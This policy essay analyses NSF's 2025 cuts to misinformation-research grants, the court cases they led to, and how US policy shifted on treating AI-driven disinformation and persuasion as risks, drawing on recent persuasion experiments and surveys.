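A fact-checker could use software that finds posts containing a false claim about vaccines to choose what to answer, an epidemiologist could use it to track a rumour, and a platform could use it to label posts. None of these uses infringes a constitutional right, since no official is suppressing speech. But an official could also use the software to order posts removed, and no researcher can prove that this will never happen. NSF did not say how likely the misuse has to be, who has to commit it, or whether safeguards count. On a literal reading, WiseDex's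 jury and the platforms' freedom to ignore its results would make no difference.

The rule also applies only to projects with "the goal of combating" misinformation. Software built to target advertisements or filter spam can also find posts for an official to suppress, but the rule does not cover its makers because they have a different goal. The rule therefore singles out researchers by what they hope to achieve, and it covers only some of the people whose work carries the same risk.

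Funders can reasonably consider misuse before they pay for research, as they do with work on dangerous pathogens, because if they wait for harm to occur, they have already funded the tool. A critic of Track F could fairly ask for the same caution about a database of forbidden claims. But such a review weighs the likelihood and size of the harm against the benefits for each project.

NSF seems to have done little of this. It told researchers in termination emails that staff had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award. Brian Stone, who was performing the director's duties, told a federal court that NSF had found grants to cut through "keyword searches and analytics", according to *Thakur v. Trump* (N.D. Cal. 2025). NSF also refused to hear appeals, reasoning that it was not accusing anyone of misconduct and so there was nothing to dispute. Researchers therefore could not contest the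 suggestion that their work might be used for censorship, or find out which use NSF had in mind.

### Counting the misinformation grants

NSF's figures do not count these grants separately. The agency named misinformation as one example of what it had cut, along with environmental justice and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). By 5 June 2025, it had listed nearly 1,700 cancelled awards of all kinds.

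The best separate count is in Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*, by a journalist who once worked in trust and safety, the part of a platform that handles moderation. He found 136 grants worth $93.9 million that the rule might affect and wrote to the lead researcher on each. He confirmed from 28 replies and some public posts that NSF had terminated at least 25 grants worth $24.5 million. The researchers had already spent most of that, leaving about $7.5 million for NSF to take back.

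He guessed that the true loss was four or five times larger, around $30 million in unspent money. That is probably too high for the first round of cuts, since people who had just lost a grant had more reason to answer him than people who had not. But his count stops at 29 April, and NSF kept cancelling awards after that. Even if NSF had cut all 136 awards, they would have been only about 8% of those on its June list.

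Some grants fit more than one category. Shiri Dori-Hacohen's project used AI to detect and reduce false or biased health information that "disproportionately hurts minority groups". NSF could have cancelled it under the misinformation rule, for its connection to diversity, or both.

Indicator found no terminated project that appeared to work directly with a platform to remove posts. Lisa Fazio's grant funded research on how repetition makes people believe false statements. Other researchers were auditing fact-checkers for bias or studying how ordinary users respond to hateful and false posts. One team planned to assess online freedom around the world. Another grant paid for teaching materials about AI and only mentioned the word "misinformation" in its abstract. Dori-Hacohen's detection work comes closest to what NSF said it feared. Most of the others are hard to connect to censorship, and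 the audits could have helped conservatives who think fact-checkers are unfair to them.

The field's history is also evidence against the idea that it was a Biden project. NSF made 174 awards mentioning misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden. Counting awards by keyword is a crude measure, but the growth clearly began before 2021.

### The argument for academic freedom

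The researchers first argue that research is speech. Boasberg accepted this for people who study platforms. He wrote that the First Amendment protects gathering and publishing information, petitioning officials and associating with others, as well as the private exchanges among researchers that come before publication. The argument is stronger for Fazio's experiments than for the matching tool WiseDex planned to sell, because a working commercial service is further from these protected activities than a journal article is.

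Defenders of the research then argue that investigations and cancellations deter such speech even when nobody bans it. A subpoena takes months of a professor's time and leaves the university with large legal bills, whether or not the professor did anything wrong. A cancelled grant stops salaries. In *Thakur*, researchers said that they had lost an intern, that a postdoctoral fellow was going unpaid and that graduate students were likely to leave for other work. Younger colleagues who see this have good reason to choose another subject.

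In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of a Marxist economist who had refused to answer a state investigator's questions about a university lecture. No majority agreed on the reason, and the case does not exempt professors from oversight. Congress funds NSF and may ask what the money supported, so Jordan had a legitimate interest in the records of a $39 million programme. His inquiry is much harder to defend where it treated studying and criticising platforms as wrongdoing.

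Finally, the researchers argue that the government may not penalise a research subject because it presumes that the people studying it hold a particular opinion. The legal dispute over the grants depends mostly on this charge of viewpoint discrimination. Fazio added that other scientists had reviewed all the cancelled grants and that NSF itself had judged them to meet the nation's needs. An unexplained reversal looks more political after peer review, although peer review does not give a scientist a permanent claim on public money.

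The researchers can consistently say that their grants did not amount to censorship and that cancelling them does. A platform's decision to label a post is private unless someone can tie it to the government, whereas NSF's decision to cancel an award is plainly the government's own. Still, each side now seems to be borrowing the other's argument, since the researchers are treating a funding decision as censorship, while Republicans who said that federal money could be used to censor are defending its withdrawal. Philip Hamburger's broad reading of "abridging", which does not require coercion, would help the researchers.

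### No right to a grant

The government answers that nobody has a right to a grant. NSF turns down many good proposals every year, and it cannot choose among them without judging their content. The researchers may still study misinformation, publish and criticise the president, but not at public expense. In *Thakur*, the government stressed that it had placed no limits on what researchers said "on the recipients' own time and dime". There is also a democratic argument that if voters elect a president who thinks a field is useless or harmful, scientists in that field should not be able to make taxpayers support it indefinitely.

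Two Supreme Court decisions support the argument that the government may choose what it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on condition that they did not use the money for abortion counselling, reasoning that it may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), performance artists challenged a law telling the arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it judged applications. The Court upheld the law, partly because awarding arts grants requires judgments about content.

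But in *Rust*, clinics delivered the government's message, whereas scientists with NSF grants report their own findings. In *Finley*, the artists challenged the law as a whole and did not claim that the agency had rejected anyone for a particular opinion. The Court warned that it would face "a different case" if the agency turned its grants into "a penalty on disfavored viewpoints". In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Court had already ruled that a university which paid for student publications could not refuse to fund a Christian newspaper because of its religious outlook.

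Suppose an NSF programme on online communication funds one team to build a detector for false claims, another to document fact-checkers' mistakes, and a third to measure network speeds. NSF can close the programme, subject to whatever Congress has required, and can probably limit the next round to network engineering. But if it keeps the programme and cancels only the detector grant because officials dislike the case for moderation, it is doing what the Supreme Court warned against in *Finley*.

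### What *Thakur v. Trump* covers

Six University of California (UC) researchers sued in June 2025 after NSF and two other agencies cancelled their grants by form letter. Judge Rita Lin ordered the agencies to reinstate the grants of two overlapping classes of UC researchers, and NSF had restored 114 by the end of June. On 26 May 2026, three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the order for one class and reversed it for the other (*Thakur v. Trump*, 2026).

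| | DEI class | Form-letter class |
|---|---|---|
| Members | UC researchers whose grants the agencies cut because of two executive orders against DEI | UC researchers whose grants the agencies cut by form letter with no specific explanation |
| Claim that Lin accepted | Viewpoint discrimination, among others | Arbitrary decision-making |
| Ninth Circuit's decision | Upheld the order | Reversed it |
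| Could it include a misinformation grant? | Only if the agency also cut the grant over DEI | Yes |

The reversal was about where to sue. The Supreme Court had ruled in August 2025 that claims to enforce the government's obligation to pay research grants are contract claims, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Morgan Christen noted in a concurrence that researchers may not be able to sue there either, because the university, not the researcher, is the party to the grant. A scientist whose only complaint is that NSF gave no sensible reason for cancelling the grant could therefore have no court to hear it.

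The judges found that the government had likely violated the First Amendment rights of the DEI class. The government did not dispute that it had chosen which grants to cancel based on the views it thought the recipients held. It argued that each grant was a "program" it could decline to fund, but the judges replied that the agencies had kept the programs and cancelled particular grants within them. They also rejected the argument that competitive grants are exempt from the rule against viewpoint discrimination.

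On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) reports that $150 million in grants was at stake. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) gives a figure of roughly $1 billion, perhaps because it includes other grants that the lower courts had ordered restored. The refusal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force without endorsing it. That ruling is preliminary and binds only federal courts in the western states.

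Misinformation grants were not part of the victory. The Ninth Circuit did not mention them, and Executive Order 14149 is not among the eight orders that the plaintiffs blamed for the cuts. A UC misinformation grant that NSF had cancelled by form letter would have been restored in June 2025 with the rest of the form-letter class. Unless DEI was also a reason for the cut, the grant would have lost that protection later in 2025, when the Ninth Circuit suspended part of Lin's order in response to the Supreme Court's August ruling. The May 2026 decision then reversed the order for that class.

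The reasoning could still help misinformation researchers who bring their own First Amendment claim. NSF named their field alongside DEI and used the same keyword method. NSF also published its objection to their goal, so they would not have to infer it from the titles of the cancelled grants.

The government could argue that misinformation can be simply a topic, whereas the Ninth Circuit called the DEI terms "inherently directional", meaning that they express a view. That argument is weak against a rule about "combating" misinformation, because combating something means taking a side. The government could also point out that NSF cancelled audits of fact-checkers, which suggests that it was avoiding a subject rather than taking a side. This argument is stronger, but careless searching also seems to have caught biodiversity projects in the DEI cuts, and that did not save those cuts in court.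 Finally, the government could say that it was protecting citizens' speech, a purpose it did not claim for the DEI cuts. To make that persuasive, it would have to explain how a study of repetition and belief threatens anybody's rights.

### The visa case

The Trump administration also used immigration law against people in this field. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. The State Department's examples of censorship included threatening Americans with arrest over posts on American platforms, and fining the platforms. In December, according to press reports, the department told consular officers to check applicants' work histories for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety, and to look for grounds to refuse visas to people who had held them.

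Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about penalties under European law, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, the firm whose ratings figured in the *Daily Wire* suit. Rubio also declared one of the five, Imran Ahmed, deportable. Ahmed is a permanent US resident whose organisation publishes reports on online hate and urges advertisers to act on them.

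The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. On 14 July Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violates the First Amendment because it burdens people who want more moderation, while a foreigner who calls for less has "no comparable reason for concern". He wrote that calling the disfavoured side "censorship" does not change this.

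The government said the policy was aimed only at people who help foreign governments censor Americans. Its lawyer told Boasberg that someone who argues for moderation but has no ties to a foreign government "has nothing to fear". The government also asked for the deference that courts usually give to immigration and foreign policy decisions, and said the coalition's members were merely anxious.

Boasberg agreed that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America, and he thought Breton was a closer case than the others. But the government could not connect the private researchers and campaigners on its list to any foreign state's power. He held that the policy would probably fail even under the more deferential test the government proposed.

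The coalition also had the kind of evidence of harm that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. Members had taken their names off its reports and website. The coalition had suspended its events in the United States and was spending tens of thousands of dollars to split its annual meeting between two countries. Emma Briant, a British scholar at Notre Dame, testified in writing that she was censoring her own articles and talks.

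The two sides then disagreed about what the stay covered. On 4 November, Boasberg granted the coalition's motion to clarify that the stay includes a disputed "paragraph 8", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's docket for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The institute's lawyers represent the coalition. Boasberg did not decide whether the government may exclude or deport any particular person.

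His account of viewpoint discrimination fits NSF's rule better than the DEI ruling does, because it concerns the same field and the same use of the word "censorship". But deportation is a much harsher penalty than losing a grant, and *Rust* and *Finley* give the government latitude over its own spending, not over visas. Neither Boasberg nor the Ninth Circuit ruled on whether NSF may refuse to fund research on combating misinformation.

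### Closing a whole unit

NSF may not need such a rule for much longer. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed dismantling the agency's Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences Directorate and spreading its remaining work across other units. The Consortium of Social Science Associations reported in *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) that NSF announced twelve funding opportunities for basic research in August 2026 and left the directorate out.

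Scientists and scientific societies sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 9 November. The directorate supplies nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in its fields, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). Spitalniak's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that NSF made the decision unilaterally and broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions.

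Closing the directorate would affect far more than misinformation research, which makes a claim of viewpoint discrimination harder to win. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the government may end a programme but may not single out the disfavoured grants within it. An administration that closes the whole directorate could therefore defund much of the psychology and political science behind misinformation research without cancelling any grant because of viewpoint. Whether NSF may do that without Congress depends on the agency's legal powers, and perhaps little on the First Amendment.

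## Effects on how AI misuse and disinformation are treated as risks

House staff criticized NSF for funding software that judges what people post, but they ended their report with a claim about AI in general. They cited an argument by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI companies, that control of AI will matter far more than control of social media. Over the next two years, Republicans extended the censorship charge from grants for moderation tools to rules about what AI models may generate.

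### Andreessen's argument

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen accepts that every platform has to restrict some content, such as child sexual abuse material. But he argues that once a company has a system for restricting content, officials and campaign groups keep finding new uses for it. He thinks this happened to social media and expects it to happen to AI, where he thinks the damage would be greater because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

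He is persuasive about the stakes. Users may never learn that a chatbot left out an argument, whereas people whose posts a platform removes often find out, and readers can look for the claim elsewhere.

The slippery-slope argument is less convincing, because companies also retreat from moderation. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme, and Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too much censorship. Also, while a moderator acts on a post that already exists, a chatbot has no unedited version to go back to, because its developer shapes every answer by choosing the training data and rewarding some replies over others. Somebody has to make those choices, and Andreessen's essay is best read as a warning against letting the government make them.

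Google gave critics an example in February 2024, when its Gemini model generated images of racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google apologised and blamed faulty tuning. The episode shows that a company can distort a model's output to serve a social goal, but it doesn't show that any official asked Google to do so.

### The December 2024 report and the sixteen letters

In December 2024 the committee's staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report on federal AI policy. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, presents it as a follow-up to the NSF report. The staff accused the Biden administration of pressing developers to suppress disfavoured speech in the name of reducing bias and misinformation. They recommended that the government stay out of companies' decisions about algorithms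 and training data, stop funding censorship-related research, and avoid regulations that would give officials leverage over developers.

Many of the policies critics attacked were public, including voluntary commitments by AI companies and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Asking a developer to reduce false or biased answers is lawful persuasion unless a threat comes with it. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. This gave officials some leverage, but the requirement concerned dangerous capabilities, not opinions.

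The House Judiciary Committee needed private communications to show coercion, and Jordan asked for them on 13 March 2025. The committee's *Letters* page lists sixteen recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Elon Musk's xAI. Jordan gave them two weeks to provide their exchanges with the Biden administration about restricting what AI systems produce. These were requests rather than subpoenas, which he had sent to eight technology companies the month before about foreign censorship.

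The committee does not appear to have published any findings from the replies, and it later turned to companies' contacts with foreign governments. In November 2025 Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI about its dealings with governments including the European Union, Britain and Brazil, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In March 2026 he wrote to ten companies, this time including xAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas covered communications with foreign regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

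In *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee said that internal company documents showed the European Commission pressing social media platforms, in more than 100 closed meetings since 2020, to change their global moderation rules. That evidence concerns platforms and European officials, while the charge that the Biden administration coerced AI companies remains an allegation.

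Republicans have also cited the history of content moderation as a reason to be wary of AI regulation in general. The Senate Commerce Committee published a document urging members considering new AI agencies to remember the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created with bipartisan support and which the document calls "an unaccountable censorship agency". This argument requires showing only that an agency set up for one purpose can take on another, not that anyone has censored a chatbot. But that risk is a better reason to limit an agency's powers than to leave AI without a regulator.

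### Removing a word from NIST's framework

The clearest official change came on 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. In it, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing AI risks.

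The censorship argument was the stated reason for the instruction. In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the instruction appears under a heading about protecting free speech. The administration wrote that the AI it buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It did not cite the NSF grants, so the instruction shows the influence of the broader argument but not of the House report.

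Critics of the instruction can point out that voluntary guidance silences nobody, because a company can read that misinformation is a risk and do nothing. The administration's best answer is that such guidance can acquire legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's companion document on generative AI. That document, from July 2024, lists "information integrity" among twelve risks and covers the use of AI in large disinformation campaigns. It contains most of the relevant guidance, but the White House named only the framework.

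In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, NIST had still not finished revising *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). NIST's page for the framework listed a revised version as "in progress", and NIST named the Action Plan's instruction among the reasons for the update. The practical effect so far is small because developers can still consult the old text, though the government has signaled that it no longer wants misinformation treated as an AI risk.

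NIST's research priorities had already shifted by March 2025, when Wired reported that the agency had sent new terms to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The terms dropped the tasks of tracing where content came from and labelling synthetic media, and added the reduction of "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Lutnick made the censorship argument openly, while the new research terms are only consistent with it.

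### What the government buys

On the day the Action Plan was released, President Trump also signed an order on the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them (quoted in the law firm Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*). The order also directed the budget office to allow for technical limits and let vendors comply in different ways.

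Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" in letters to AI companies. He said the government was using its buying power to push them towards certain political viewpoints, and urged them to fight the order. Jordan, a Republican, had made a similar charge against the Biden administration.

The government can fairly reply that an agency may specify the software its own staff use, just as it may decide what its press office says. That reply is weaker if a company changes the model it sells to everyone in order to keep federal contracts, because an official's idea of neutrality would then shape answers to the public. Markey's example was a statement by xAI's chatbot Grok that the company had tried to train it to appeal to the right, which is poor evidence because a chatbot can be wrong about its own training.

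### Deepfake research

In its 2025 cuts, NSF cancelled a grant to a team in Rochester, New York, that was working on ways to detect deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, video or images that pass for recordings of real people. The reason was probably NSF's rule against "combating" misinformation, but this is unproven because its form letters gave no specific reason for each cut.

A detector could meet that rule's "could be used" test, because an official could in theory use it to find satire and order its removal. But the detector estimates whether software made or altered a recording, not whether vaccines work or an election was fair, so it is much further from judging opinions than WiseDex was. The 2020 law on manipulated media had also directed NSF to support this kind of research.

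The administration still treats deepfakes as dangerous. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the law firm Paul Hastings notes that the plan describes malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the courts, where someone could submit fabricated evidence. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Officials thus accept AI fakery as a risk when it harms an identifiable victim or corrupts a trial, but they became suspicious when researchers called it misinformation. Much of the technical work is the same in both cases.

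### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company rated each model from low to critical, and could release it only if the rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. It rated GPT-4o at the bottom of the medium range for persuasion.

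On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which it now limited to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

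OpenAI made this change a month after Jordan wrote to the company and three days before NSF announced its rule, so the timing looks suspicious. But OpenAI's published reasons do not mention censorship, and they make sense without it. A propaganda campaign usually does its damage gradually and alongside many other influences, so it fits poorly in a framework designed for sudden catastrophes. OpenAI may also have welcomed the political relief, though no public document shows that it did. The change coincided with the censorship argument, but the public evidence does not show that the argument caused it.

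Relying on investigations instead of persuasion tests has a drawback, because investigators catch misuse after a model is released, while a test can reveal a dangerous ability beforehand. A manipulated election might also be very hard to remedy, even if nobody dies.

OpenAI continued to report influence campaigns. In its first such report, in May 2024, it described five from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and judged that none had gained a much larger audience through its services. The campaigns it described on 8 October 2026 were more ambitious, as The Record reported that month in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials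 denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments drew little attention.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keeps influence and manipulation among the main misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The experts concluded that AI-written content can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that real-world manipulation is documented but not widespread. Their report is compatible with OpenAI's document because they were surveying risks of many sizes, while OpenAI was deciding which ones should block a release. But the experts treated manipulation as a risk even though they acknowledged that the evidence of harm was thin.

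### What the persuasion experiments measured

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and measured whether people agreed with a position more after a persuasive conversation than a control group did.

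| Experiment | Who talked to the model | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, United States, 2024 (2,306 people) | Likely Trump voters, with a pro-Harris model | 3.9 |
| Lin, United States, 2024 (same experiment) | Likely Harris voters, with a pro-Trump model | 1.5 |
| Lin, Canada and Poland, 2025 (about 3,600 people) | Supporters of the opposing side | About 10 |
| Hackenburg, Britain, most persuasive set-up | All participants | 15.9 |
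| Hackenburg, Britain, same set-up | Those who disagreed at the start | 26.1 |

Lin's team measured support for a candidate, while Hackenburg's measured agreement on an issue, which is usually easier to change, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. Even the American figure of 3.9 points was about four times the effect earlier researchers measured for campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg's team also found that tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point to a model's persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Both worked mainly by getting the model to make a larger number of factual claims, and both tended to make those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate.

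Lin's team found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A developer who trained a model to avoid falsehoods would therefore probably constrain pro-conservative arguments more often, even with no political aim. Mosleh and colleagues found the same difficulty with low-quality news on Twitter, so the dispute over unequal moderation will extend to AI models.

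### From an experiment to an election

These effects were real, but the participants had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first. The average effect on a population is roughly the immediate shift, times the share of it that lasts, times the share of people reached. Hackenburg's team found that around 40% of the effect remained after a month in the conversations they followed up. If that also held for the 15.9-point set-up, and a campaign got 2% of voters to have such a conversation, the average voter would move by about 0.13 points. If half of all voters had one, the average shift would be about 3.2 points.

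A covert campaign is unlikely to reach half the electorate, but a popular assistant could. Whoever controls a widely used model could therefore move opinion across a country, and the experiments are the best empirical support for Andreessen's argument. They are equally good evidence for testing how persuasive models are before release. People who fear government control of chatbots have as much reason to want those tests as people who fear foreign propaganda.

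In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe how disinformation campaigns could overcome limited reach. One operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, join existing communities and adjust their messages as people respond. The personas could make a fringe view look popular by agreeing with one another, without having to win many arguments. They could also fill the web with material that later models are trained on. The article forecasts these harms and proposes remedies, but it does not measure damage. One remedy is a network of observatories that would share evidence of such campaigns. To House Republicans, an American version would look a lot like the Election Integrity Partnership.

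In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make the best case that the danger is overstated. They argue that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and that a larger supply changes little because people have limited attention and demand for them. They also argue that more realistic fakes add little, since propagandists have long succeeded with crude ones, such as real photographs with false captions.

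The 2024 elections mostly bore them out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half the cases, and thought that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

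That record is a limited guide to late 2026. Those campaigns used much weaker models and mostly made images and recordings, not long conversations. Researchers also count only the fakes they recognise, so they miss personas that pass for human. The Russian operation of 2026 did more than post spam, since officials had to answer its forgeries. Their denials show that the claims spread, but not that anyone voted differently because of them. No study has yet shown that AI-generated disinformation decided a national election.

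### Public and expert opinion

Surveys show no large change in how people see the risk. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information, fell from 55% in 2023 to 51% in 2025. The share who wanted technology companies to do it fell from 65% to 60%. The censorship argument may have contributed to these declines, but a new president took office between the polls, and some people may have trusted the new government less with that power. The questions were also about remedies, and a person can worry about false information but still oppose letting officials restrict it.

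Pew found in 2024 that 66% of American adults and 70% of AI experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. That survey came before the policy changes of 2025, so it cannot show their effect. American officials' language has changed far more than the risk rankings in the World Economic Forum's survey of experts and leaders around the world. The survey ranks global risks over the next two years, and misinformation and disinformation came first in the 2024 and 2025 reports and second in 2026, behind economic conflict between states.
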